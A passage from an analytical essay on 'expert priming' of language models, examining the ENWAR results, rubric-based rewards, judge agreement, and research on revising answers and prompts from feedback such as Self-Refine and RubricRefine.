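The expert's work added only 0.3 points to the score from step-by-step reasoning, and only 1.1 points when combined with memory and routing. Nazar and colleagues credit most of the improvement to structured reasoning and regard priming mainly as a way to make answers more consistent.

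The metric also complicates the comparison, because it combines two kinds of scoring. Nazar and colleagues wrote a reference answer for each prompt. Fields with a definite value, such as the beam number and the handover decision, had to match it strictly. For the explanations, software converted both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 82.5% therefore does not mean that 82.5% of the answers were right. Priming also gave the responses a prescribed format "for consistent parsing". If this helped the scoring software find the fields in primed answers, part of the gain came from formatting, like the gain that Cheng and colleagues removed by correcting their marking.

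The sample is also small, with only 50 prompts behind each score for a given combination of sensors. If every answer were either right or wrong, a score near 82% would have a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50), or 5.4 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a 95% margin of error of about ±15 points. Partial credit probably makes the scores less variable. But even if individual answers had a standard deviation of only 15 points, the margin would be about ±6 points, 20 times the difference between priming and step-by-step reasoning. The evidence for the 13.1-point gain over the plain prompt is stronger, though that gain would still fall within the 15-point margin for right-or-wrong answers.

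If both setups answered the same 50 prompts, subtracting their scores prompt by prompt would allow a sharper comparison, because it would remove the effect of some prompts being harder than others. An average difference of 0.3 points would be distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of those 50 differences were below about 1.1 points. The two setups would have to score almost identically on nearly every prompt, which is unlikely. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B got 183 of 1,319 maths problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of them were the same problems. Nazar and colleagues report no scores for individual prompts, so nobody else can do the subtraction.

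### The latency figures

The other evidence for priming is speed. The primed 3B model needed at most 222.7 milliseconds to choose the predictors and issue the calls, while an unprimed 3B model with a prompt template needed 618.8 milliseconds. The slowest predictor adds another 67 milliseconds, so the primed system finishes just within the 300-millisecond limit, which the unprimed system far exceeds.

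A speedup from priming is surprising because the added context gives the model more text to process. Priming could save time by shortening the output, since models generate one token at a time. In the published session, the first answer called two components twice, and an unprimed model may do that often. Software can also cache the calculations for text that never changes. Nazar and colleagues list caching among their optimisations, but a fixed template could benefit from it just as much.

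The times also hardly depend on model size. A primed 70B model took 242.6 milliseconds, only 9% longer than the 3B model, though it has more than 20 times as many weights. Something other than the model's calculations seems to take up most of the time, and it may have differed between the primed and unprimed setups. Counts of the tokens read and written in each setup would help settle this.

A simpler explanation would be that the deployed system reads less text because it leaves out both the template and the priming text. With the original weights, quality should then fall back to where it started, as in the thought experiment. Fine-tuning could preserve the quality, which again raises the question of whether the LoRA training included the language model.

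One could test whether the saved text alone produces the gain by putting it in front of the same 50 prompts and running them on the publicly available Llama 3.2-3B, with no added weights. A score near 82.5% would mean the text is enough. A score near 69.4% would suggest that the gain depended on changed weights or on something in the context that nobody saved.

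## A fixed expert rubric as the reward

The priming loop stops when the reward passes the threshold, so the quality of the finished prompt depends on how the rubric scores an answer.

### From an answer to a number

A rubric used as a reward is a function that takes a case x and an answer y and returns one number. Whoever writes it has to settle four things: the criteria, the scale for scoring each one, how much each counts, and the rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is a weighted average:

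R(x, y) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_K s_K

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion and a₁ is its share of the total, and the K shares add up to 1. (These shares are also called weights, but they have nothing to do with the weights inside the model.)

Nazar and colleagues don't publish how ENWAR's three axes are weighted or combined, and they give only the total scores for their example session. If each axis ran from 0 to 10 and the total were their average, the three scores behind the final 9.1 would add up to 27.3, so correctness could have been anywhere from 7.3 to 10. The second answer, which scored 7.3 without naming a beam, could have scored as low as 1.9 on correctness.

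Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. ENWAR's rubric is analytic, but much of its correctness axis could be split into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report names a beam, whether that beam is the one the predictor recommended, and whether the model called each component only once. Software could check all of these, leaving the expert to judge the reasons.

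The wording of the criteria matters as much as their number. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric and its judge as one measuring instrument, so changing the rubric changes the instrument. In its example, a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge whose rubric requires only "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days, because the rubric doesn't require the judge to check facts against the shop's policy.

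### What an average hides

The invented answer from earlier scores 6 for correctness and 10 for both justification and clarity. Its average of 8.67 passes the threshold of 8.5, although it might well have the wrong beam. If the three axes have equal weight and justification and clarity get full marks, an answer passes with any correctness score above 5.5.

Giving correctness more weight helps only partly. The invented answer fails once correctness counts for 37.5% of the total, but even at 50%, an answer that scores 7.1 for correctness and full marks elsewhere still passes.

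The alternative is to set a minimum score for each criterion, or only for the most important one. The rules give different results for three invented answers:

| Correctness, justification, clarity | Average | Average above 8.5 | Every score above 8.5 | Average above 8.5, correctness at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 10 | 8.67 | pass | fail | fail |
| 9, 9, 8 | 8.67 | pass | fail | pass |
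| 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | pass | pass | pass |

The first two answers have the same average, but most people would want to accept only the second. Requiring every score to be above 8.5 rejects both.

That strict rule is also more sensitive to scoring noise. Suppose an answer deserves 9 on all three axes, and the expert's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The average will exceed 8.5 about 96% of the time, because errors on different axes partly cancel. All three scores will exceed 8.5 only about 60% of the time, because one low score is enough to reject the answer. The rule in the last column accepts the answer about 94% of the time, so a minimum for correctness alone lowers acceptance only slightly.

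In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners as they built checks for a model's outputs. One of them asked for something similar, distinguishing criteria where some failures are acceptable from those where "this must absolutely pass".

Other work builds such conditions into the scoring. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt for a model judge that compares two answers. The judge must first pick out a "Gatekeeper Criterion", the most important rule it can check objectively, such as a word limit or a required format. Criteria such as "write clearly" can't be gatekeepers. To repair a faulty rubric, Roy and colleagues allow edits such as caps on the maximum score and "non-compensation rules", which keep strength in one respect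 from making up for weakness in another.

An average also treats the criteria as independent, but they often aren't. Chen and colleagues describe work showing that a plain weighted sum gives false credit when one criterion is a prerequisite for another. In ENWAR, a well-argued case for handing the car to the wrong station could earn full marks for clarity and perhaps most of the marks for justification. One could instead score the reasons only if the decision passes.

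### Reasons to keep the rubric fixed

Whatever the combining rule, the rubric is supposed to stay the same throughout priming, mainly so that the scores can be compared. If the expert had dropped a criterion between the second and third answers, nobody could tell how much of the rise from 7.3 to 9.1 came from improvement in the answer. A fixed rubric also ensures that the expert's corrections from one round still apply in the next.

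The rubric's exact wording should also stay fixed. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which model judges changed their verdicts when someone reworded the rubric without changing its meaning. In another study, small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in the targeted area by up to 27.9%, while its results on general benchmarks stayed about the same. A human expert is probably less sensitive to wording, but a team that replaces the expert with a model to save time should keep the text identical and record its version.

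Unlike a reward model, a written rubric also lists its criteria in lines that people can inspect. A network operator who thinks clarity counts for too much can point to the relevant line and argue about it.

Finally, a rubric needs no training data, though a good one may take a lot of work. For example, 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, a set of medical test questions. ENWAR needs only one rubric, for one kind of report, and a specialist could draft it in an afternoon.

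### Criteria that nobody wrote down

The main objection to a fixed rubric is that its author won't think of everything, because experts often apply standards they have never put into words. After reading the first ENWAR answer, the expert asked for more of the detected objects and more detail about them. None of the rubric's three axes is specifically about objects, although "complete" might cover them. The expert may have wanted them from the start, but a second judge with only the rubric could easily have ignored them.

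This objection also has a theoretical version. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true measure of quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. This shows only that no rubric works for every conceivable purpose. A rubric for handover reports may be useless for poetry and still work well for those reports. The theorem matters more for a general assistant, which receives many kinds of requests, and some methods handle that variety by writing a new rubric for each task.

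A model can recover some missing criteria from an expert's comments. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a rubric from reviewers' comments on passages of text. The model then used the rubric to predict the comments on other passages, compared its predictions with the real comments, and revised the rubric where they differed. A model judge scored from 0 to 10 how well the predictions matched the real comments on new documents from nine tasks, including research proposals and student essays. The average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first inferred rubric and 4.93 after revision.

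Most of the gain therefore came from writing the criteria down at all. Revision helped a lot on a health task, where the score rose from 3.84 to 4.75, but on a materials-science task the score fell slightly. By the judge's scores, even the revised rubrics missed much of what the reviewers had in mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro both made the predictions and judged them, so the absolute scores may not mean much.

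A priming session produces the same kind of raw material. If an expert keeps making a comment that no criterion covers, the rubric probably lacks a criterion.

### Graders who change their minds

A harder problem for a fixed rubric is that people's criteria change while they grade. Shankar and colleagues gave their nine practitioners a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes. All nine started with a prompt for extracting entity names from 100 tweets, and three edited it.

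Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities must be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count.

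Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs, because people need criteria to grade but have to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria are. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in a single short session on a task that wasn't their own. An engineer who has worked on handovers for ten years presumably has firmer views on what a good handover report contains. Still, the engineer may never have read a report written by a language model, which makes its own kinds of mistakes.

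The two kinds of drift affect a priming loop very differently. Adding a criterion usually makes the rubric stricter, and the expert has learned something about the task. Relaxing "all" to "most" moves the standard towards what the model already does, so an output with eight proper nouns out of ten fails the first version and passes the second. The practitioners may have been right that the original rule was too strict, but if they relax it in the middle of a session, the score rises even though the outputs haven't improved.

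The expert can revise the rubric between sessions but keep it fixed during each one. They first read a batch of unprimed outputs (one participant thought everyone should look at 20 before choosing criteria), then write the rubric and run a session. During the session they list ideas for new criteria, and afterward they decide which to adopt.

After a revision to the rubric, the expert has to score the old answers again. Suppose an accepted answer averaged 9.1 on three criteria and scores 4 on a new fourth one. Its average falls to 7.8, and it no longer passes. ENWAR's ten sessions produced only about 40 scored answers, so rescoring them all would be feasible.

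Experts can change how they apply a rubric even when its wording is fixed. The two practitioners with the proper-noun rule could have kept its wording and become more lenient. Experts may also stick to a standard they no longer believe in. One participant twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think the output was bad. A simple check is to mix a few early answers, unlabelled, into the last batch. If the answer that scored 2.4 now gets 4, the expert has become more lenient, and later scores need correcting or at least a warning.

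### How well judges agree

Two experts can read the same rule differently from the start. All the practitioners Shankar and colleagues observed had a criterion against hashtags in the output. For the tweet tag #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol, so they would grade the output "Nike" differently. Professional essay raters try to prevent these disagreements by scoring sample essays together and discussing their differences before the real grading. Nazar and colleagues don't mention such a step.

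The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, tested how closely model judges match experts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of grading on four sets of answers that experts had already scored:

- 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6
- 48 long answers about biology, scored against lists of up to 22 items
- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6
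- 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how far the model complied

The simplest method puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for a score. The other methods have a model rewrite the rubric first, use software to optimise the grading prompt on synthetic examples, have the judge score weighted sub-criteria, or have the judge check each item on a list in a separate call. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Lower is better, and a dash means there is no result for that combination.

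| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one prompt | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| Optimised on synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| One call per item | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | 0.187 | – | – |

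The simplest method was best or nearly best everywhere, though weaker judges sometimes did better when judging one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. All five models compared are now old, and current ones may well make smaller errors.

GPT-4.1 also graded at least as well as people without expertise. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that its error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on essays. On biology the difference was 1.5 points, which could be chance. The comparison included only three non-experts for each subject. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for $0.19, while a person took five hours and cost $300.

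An error of 0.12 to 0.13 would be 1.2 to 1.3 points on ENWAR's scale, about twice the 0.6 points by which the last answer passed, so replacing the ENWAR expert with a model judge of this quality could easily turn a pass into a fail, or the reverse. The human expert's error might be smaller, but nobody has measured it. Dev and colleagues' figures don't show how closely experts agree either, because the comparison uses a combined score where several experts scored the same answer. For about 40 answers, the money saved by a model judge hardly matters, and having a second expert score the same answers would be more useful.

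Model judges also disagree with one another. Roy and colleagues tested general-purpose rubrics from six sources with three model judges and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The best source reached 0.58. When one judge compared the same pairs of answers again, it picked a different winner for 13.9% of them, even with the most stable rubrics.

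High agreement between judges wouldn't prove that a rubric is good, since they can all misread it in the same way. Some criteria are also easy to apply but nearly irrelevant. Roy and colleagues note that two answers often differ in length, yet people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Keeping only the criteria that pointed towards the answer people preferred raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

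In some fields, scoring by criteria may be the wrong approach. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the correct ranking of answers, while comparing two answers at a time gave 0.908. An expert could also prime a model by judging whether each new answer is better than the last. But comparisons don't show whether either answer is good enough to use, so the loop would need another way to decide when to stop.

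### Rubrics rewritten by a model

A rubric written for people may not be the best one for a model judge. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had models rewrite the rubrics that they used to grade essays. In each of ten rounds, the model graded ten essays and explained its scores, then received the human scores and proposed a new rubric. The software kept the new rubric only if it improved agreement with human scores on 100 other essays.

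Harada and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ d² · observed) / (Σ d² · expected by chance)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and the sums run over all possible pairs of scores, with each pair counted as often as it occurs. A disagreement of two points therefore counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

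They used two essay collections, ASAP and TOEFL11, and three starting rubrics: the official one, a simplified version, and a one-sentence instruction to rate the essay on the scale.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, original | ASAP, rewritten | TOEFL11, original | TOEFL11, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

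On both collections, a rubric that started as one sentence gave the best result, beating the carefully written official rubric. The rewritten rubrics had more explicit rules of the form "if the essay does this, give that score".

Rewriting did not help every model, though. Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next-80B. Rewriting improved agreement over the official rubric for four of the five models on ASAP, by as much as 0.47, but for only two on TOEFL11. The researchers suggest that TOEFL11, which has only three final score levels, may have offered too few errors to learn from. The ASAP test set had only 179 essays, all on one topic.

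The target throughout was human raters' scores, and the rewritten rubrics were better instructions for reproducing them. The raters still defined what counted as good, so these results don't show that the official rubrics describe good writing badly.

Dev and colleagues got much worse results from rewriting, perhaps because they didn't test the new rubric against experts' scores. Their model rewrote the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed. GPT-4.1's error then hardly changed on essays but more than quadrupled on the harmful requests. Their optimised prompts, which were tested on synthetic examples scored by models, usually did worse than the plain rubric too.

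A team that primes its model and wants a model to judge the answers could therefore let a model rewrite the rubric between sessions, provided the team uses expert scores to choose which version to keep. Harada and colleagues needed 200 scored essays for this, about five times the number of answers that the ENWAR experts scored in all ten sessions.

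## Turning a score and a comment into a better prompt

In a priming session, the expert scores an answer and writes a comment, and then the model tries again. The comment can improve that answer or the prompt that the model will receive with every later case, but only a better prompt is useful after the session ends.

### Repairing an answer and repairing a prompt

Suppose a hospital wants a model to write to family doctors when patients go home. The prompt asks for a short letter with the diagnosis, the treatment and the patient's medicines. The first letter lists metformin without a dose. The expert scores it 6 out of 10 and comments, "Add the dose of metformin, 500 mg twice a day." The model adds the dose, and the new letter scores 9.

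The next patient takes warfarin. The comment fixed one letter but didn't change the prompt, so if the software starts a new conversation with that prompt, the model still has no instruction about doses and may well leave out the warfarin dose too. Saving the comment with the prompt wouldn't help much, because it is about another patient's medicine, and at worst the model might put metformin in the wrong letter. The prompt needs a general version of the comment, such as "For every medicine, give the dose and how often the patient takes it."

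In the notation used so far, with f for the feedback, the two loops are:

- answer revision: y′ is drawn from p(y′ | c, x, y, f, w), and c stays the same
- prompt revision: c ← Revise(c, f), and the model then answers new cases with the new c

Answer revision looks for a high reward on one case x. Prompt revision looks for the prompt with the highest total reward over many cases:

best prompt = the c that maximises Σ (average reward on x with prompt c), summed over cases x

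*PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to improve prompts for models that control agents in tasks with many steps, such as moving boxes around a grid. The software tries each candidate prompt from several starting positions and averages the scores. When the agent fails, rules that people wrote in advance produce a comment, such as that the agent is stuck in a loop or has caused a collision. A model then summarises ten randomly chosen comments and writes new prompts. Frequent errors will probably appear several times among the ten, while one-off errors will usually be missing. Averaged over the tasks, the resulting prompts beat those from the best earlier methods by 10.6% to 29.3%, depending on the model.

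Chen and colleagues contrast this with Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its own failure and retries the same case. Reflexion needs several attempts at every new case, whereas a finished prompt needs one. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA also revise prompts automatically. In the ENWAR session, the expert wrote the eight headings in reply to a single answer, but they were general enough to serve any case.

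### Kinds of edit

An expert who has noticed the missing dose could change the prompt in at least four ways:

- add an example, such as a finished letter with a complete list of medicines;
- clarify an instruction, replacing "the patient's medicines" with "each medicine, its dose and how often the patient takes it";
- prescribe a format, such as a table with a column for the dose;
- forbid the error: "Never list a medicine without a dose."

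A table makes a missing dose easy to spot, and software can check for it. An example conveys more at once, including things the expert didn't intend, such as the length of that letter.

Revising a prompt should include merging or deleting redundant text, which is easy to forget. When Yoshida and colleagues had a model revise rubrics, it could merge or remove redundant criteria, as well as add a missing one, split one that was too broad or clarify when one applied.

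It also helps to make one edit at a time. When models rewrote grading prompts for Harada and colleagues, they added bold type and a summary table along with explicit scoring rules. The software kept or rejected each new version as a whole, so the improved agreement with human graders doesn't show that the bold type helped.

### Learning from a bare number

A model can infer from a score of 6 that a letter was mediocre, but not what to change. Given many scored attempts, it might identify what the good ones have in common.

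Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, report that models can improve their answers using scores without comments. They had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, where the player uses simple arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 also rated how likely each step was to lead to 24, and the software added the attempt and its scores to the context. The prompts then alternated between requests for something new and requests for the best answer based on the earlier attempts. Within 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of the 100 puzzles at least once. It solved 47% with written self-criticism and 49% with independent attempts.

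The improvement could also come from seeing the earlier attempts, whatever their scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by altering the scores. On coding problems and in a simulated science laboratory, Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts by nearly the same amount whether the scores were correct, random, missing or reversed. They then gave six models a fixed set of attempts at 60 coding problems, which made 360 combinations of model and problem. Correct scores helped more than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of these. In another 133 the attempts helped, but false scores worked at least as well, and in the remaining 213 there was no improvement.

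The models tended to copy earlier attempts in their context. The share of Qwen's programs that matched one of ten stored attempts rose from 16.3% without any attempts in the context to 34.3% with them. Marking every attempt as a failure only lowered this to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the rate fell to about 12%.

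These results suggest that an expert should write the lesson into the prompt and remove the failed answer. Forbidding an error may do little while an example of it is still in the context. If the expert keeps a good answer as an example for later ones, its position also matters. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the list, the share of programs that copied it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%.

The two papers conflict, since Song and colleagues found that performance dropped without the rewards. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues used open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and some of the cheaper commercial ones, and they leave open whether models above 100 billion would behave differently. ENWAR's model has only 3 billion, so I expect the scores of 2.4 and 7.3 contributed much less than the comments that came with them.

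People can also give feedback by choosing between results instead of writing a score or comment. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes six reward functions, which are short programs that score the movements of a simulated robot. Software trains a robot controller on each function, and a person watches videos of the six results and picks the best and the worst. The model then writes six new functions. Five rounds take 49 comparisons, and Yu and colleagues report that older methods needed over 30 times as many to do equally well. But the model also received measurements from the training runs, in addition to the person's choices. As in priming, the result is reusable text, but the controllers learn by changing their weights.

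### Free comments

A comment can give the reason for a verdict, which a model otherwise has to infer. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model revised 1,257 answers, once from experts' criticism and once from their votes. When it used the criticism, it mainly improved the structure, adding summaries and tables for busy executives. The revisions based on votes more often made the answers longer and added best-practice advice that the experts had not explicitly asked for.

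Experts are expensive, so much of the research uses models to write the comments. An early example is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the context. Across seven tasks, this improved results by an average of about 20 percentage points compared with a single answer.

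Madaan and colleagues also varied how specific the comments were. For slow code, a specific comment might be "avoid repeated calculations in the loop" and a generic one might be "make the code more efficient."

| Task | Specific comments | Generic comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

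Specific comments worked best each time, but the margins varied widely. The same model had scored 23.9 on code with a single answer, so a quarter of its small gain there came from rewriting alone.

In mathematics the method hardly helped, with gains of at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT said everything looked good for 94% of the maths answers, and self-criticism can't fix errors the model doesn't notice. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains rose to more than 5 points.

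Later tests found the same weakness on a wider range of tasks. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. In one test, 34 models revised their answers over five turns without any guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained only 1.8 points from revising, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at critiquing their own work.

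Longer comments can make revisions worse. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated sentences from parliamentary debates, then revised the translations after a model had commented on them. An automatic quality measure fell from 83.46 for the original translations to 82.13 for the revised ones. Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the comments in short and long versions, keeping each comment's score, main issue and recommendation the same. Translations revised with the short versions, which were less than half the original length, scored 83.30, compared with 80.67 for the long versions. The short versions led to higher scores in all 42 combinations of model and language pair.

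Short comments avoided most of the damage but didn't improve on the first draft. Many of the translations were already good, and criticizing a good sentence may lead the model to make it worse. An expert who comments only on real faults should do less harm. Liu and colleagues also left out models with about 3 billion weights because these often failed to follow instructions for revising, which is more worrying for ENWAR.

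### Lists of failed criteria

The third kind of feedback lists the criteria an answer failed. For the second hospital letter, it might be "Every medicine has a dose: fail. Warfarin has none."

When Lee and colleagues told the models which checklist items they had failed, revision started to work. Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4% within five turns. The judge used the same checklist for the final score, so the result shows that strong models can fix faults they are told about, but it is weak evidence about qualities the checklist leaves out. The small Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points with the same help.

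Knowing which criterion an answer failed may not be enough to fix it. In *CriticGen* (2026), a model therefore produces a score from 0 to 5 for each criterion, along with a reason, a concrete edit (such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion) and a revised answer.

Lists of failed criteria also help with revising the prompt. A criterion such as "every medicine has a dose" applies to every case, so it can go into the prompt as it is, while a free comment is often about one case and needs rewording first. An expert can also count failures across a batch of letters. If 14 of 20 letters fail on doses and one fails on spelling, the instruction about doses should come first.

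### RubricRefine

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) compares free-form criticism with lists of failed criteria on programs that models write to operate software tools, for example to plan a trip. Each program can run only once, because a booking or payment may be impossible to undo. Many faulty programs finish without an error message but give the wrong result, so the model has to find the mistake before running the program.

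The loop works as follows:

1. A model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric for that task. The criteria cover the choice of tools, the way the program calls them, the origin of each value and the form of the final output.
2. The model writes a program.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, judges the program without running it. It marks each criterion as pass or fail, gives reasons and corrections, and assigns a score from 1 to 10. A program that lacks a required call can get at most 4, and one that fails any critical check at most 7.
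4. The model rewrites the program. It gets a fresh prompt with the task, the rubric, the previous program and the latest feedback, without the rest of the history.
5. The loop ends at a score of 10, after two rounds without a higher score, or after five rounds. The program with the highest score then runs.

In one task, the model had to decode "4d4f5252", a message whose letters had been shifted by two and then converted to hexadecimal. The first program tried to undo the shift before converting the code back to letters. Every call was valid, but the result would have been gibberish. The judge gave it 3, and the failed criteria showed that the steps were in the wrong order. The second program converted the code to MORR, then shifted each letter back by two to get the correct answer, KMPP, and scored 10.

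LeVine and colleagues tested seven models on 48 tasks from the M3ToolEval benchmark, with ten trials for each model and method. Success means the program produced the correct value when it ran.

| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| One pass | 0.62 |
| Best of five, by the model's own rating | 0.62 |
| Free self-criticism (Self-Refine) | 0.64 |
| Best of five, by a fixed rubric | 0.68 |
| Best of five, by a rubric for each task | 0.69 |
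| Running the program and revising after errors | 0.74 |
| Revision with a fixed rubric | 0.78 |
| Revision with a rubric for each task | 0.86 |

Free self-criticism raised success by 0.21 on both open models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B, but lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06 on the five commercial ones, so its average gain was small. Revision with a rubric for each task was the best method on every model, with scores between 0.84 and 0.88.

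On the four OpenAI models, where the team tracked improvement round by round, nearly all of it came from the first repair. About 90% of tasks finished within two rounds, so the five-round limit rarely mattered. Using the same model as writer and judge doesn't seem to explain the gains. Success was 0.861 with GPT-4.1 writing and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, and 0.852 with GPT-4.1 doing both, though only three trials used the mixed pair.

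The gains were largest where one call depended on the result of another. The OpenAI models' scores rose from below 0.5 to about 0.9 on travel planning but hardly changed on tasks that were mostly arithmetic. On API-Bank, a benchmark that mostly tests single calls, the method scored about 0.03 below a single pass. The model-written rubric often specified the wrong call because the model lacked information about how far the conversation had progressed. The fixed rubric avoided most of these errors.

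### Picking the best of five answers

Revision produces several answers, so some of its advantage could come from having more attempts. The best-of-five methods test this by having the model write five programs independently and a judge pick the one to run. Even with a rubric for each task, best-of-five reached only 0.69.

A judge can only pick from programs the model has already written. Gemma's single programs for travel planning were correct about 2% of the time, so a set of five rarely contained a correct one. Revision can produce a program that the model would hardly ever write without feedback. It also uses the whole list of failed criteria, whereas picking uses only the total score. On GPT-4.1, revision also cost less and ran faster, at about $0.14 and 30 seconds per task, compared with $0.27 and 77 seconds for picking with a rubric.

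### How reliable the top score was

The loop stops early only at a score of 10, so lower scores don't need to be accurate. Gemma's lower scores were inaccurate: 60% of the programs it scored 6 were right, but none of those it scored 8 were. However, of the 329 programs that got a 10, 87% were right.

That figure depends on where the programs came from. When the same model judged independent programs for the best-of-five test, only 77% of those with a 10 were right. On travel planning, 13 sets of five contained a program with a 10, and the chosen program was wrong in all 13. A judge's accuracy on revised answers therefore doesn't carry over to other answers. A reliable 10 also doesn't justify a lower threshold, because with τ at 7.5 the loop would have accepted Gemma's 8s.

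### When the documentation was wrong

The rubric came from the tools' documentation, so LeVine and colleagues tested the effect of damaging that documentation in experiments with GPT-4o. Cutting a quarter to three quarters of each description hurt both one pass and revision badly, but revision still scored about 0.2 higher. They then replaced the names of the tools' inputs with meaningless ones that the tools would not accept. One pass fell from 0.713 to 0.600, while revision fell from 0.831 to 0.421, which is 0.179 below the unrefined baseline.

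A model that wrote a program in one pass could often get the names right even where the documentation had them wrong. In the revision loop, the rubric turned the wrong names into requirements, so the judge made the model replace correct calls with wrong ones. An outdated rule in an expert's rubric can likewise make the answers worse while the score goes up.

### Differences from expert priming

RubricRefine gives better evidence than ENWAR that feedback from a rubric improves answers, because its final measure is whether the program works, not the rubric's own score. Unlike expert priming, it uses a model for all the judging, and its loop repairs one program for one task. It doesn't save an improved prompt, so the next task starts from the beginning.

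RubricRefine's "fixed" rubric is a generic list of checks that a model applies to every task, so it is also not an expert's rubric in the ENWAR sense. Both of RubricRefine's rubrics stay unchanged while the model revises a program. The comparison between 0.78 and 0.86 is therefore between generic and task-specific criteria, and it doesn't show that changing a rubric during a session would help.

The one-pass baseline used the same long prompt as the revision loop, with dozens of general rules on how to call tools and where values should come from. Those rules overlap heavily with the rubric's criteria, yet one pass succeeded only 62% of the time. Checking each program against a fixed rubric raised this to 78%. On these tasks, good general instructions did not replace feedback on the individual answer, which a primed model doesn't get once it is in use.

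## What reaching the threshold proves

Nobody scores a primed model's reports once the model is in use, so an operator has to rely on the result of the priming session. In ENWAR, a session succeeds if an answer scores above 8.5 within 20 rounds. It takes further assumptions, which aren't tested in the session, to conclude that priming always reaches this threshold, that the accepted answer is good, or that the model will do equally well on the next case.

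### Whether the loop ends

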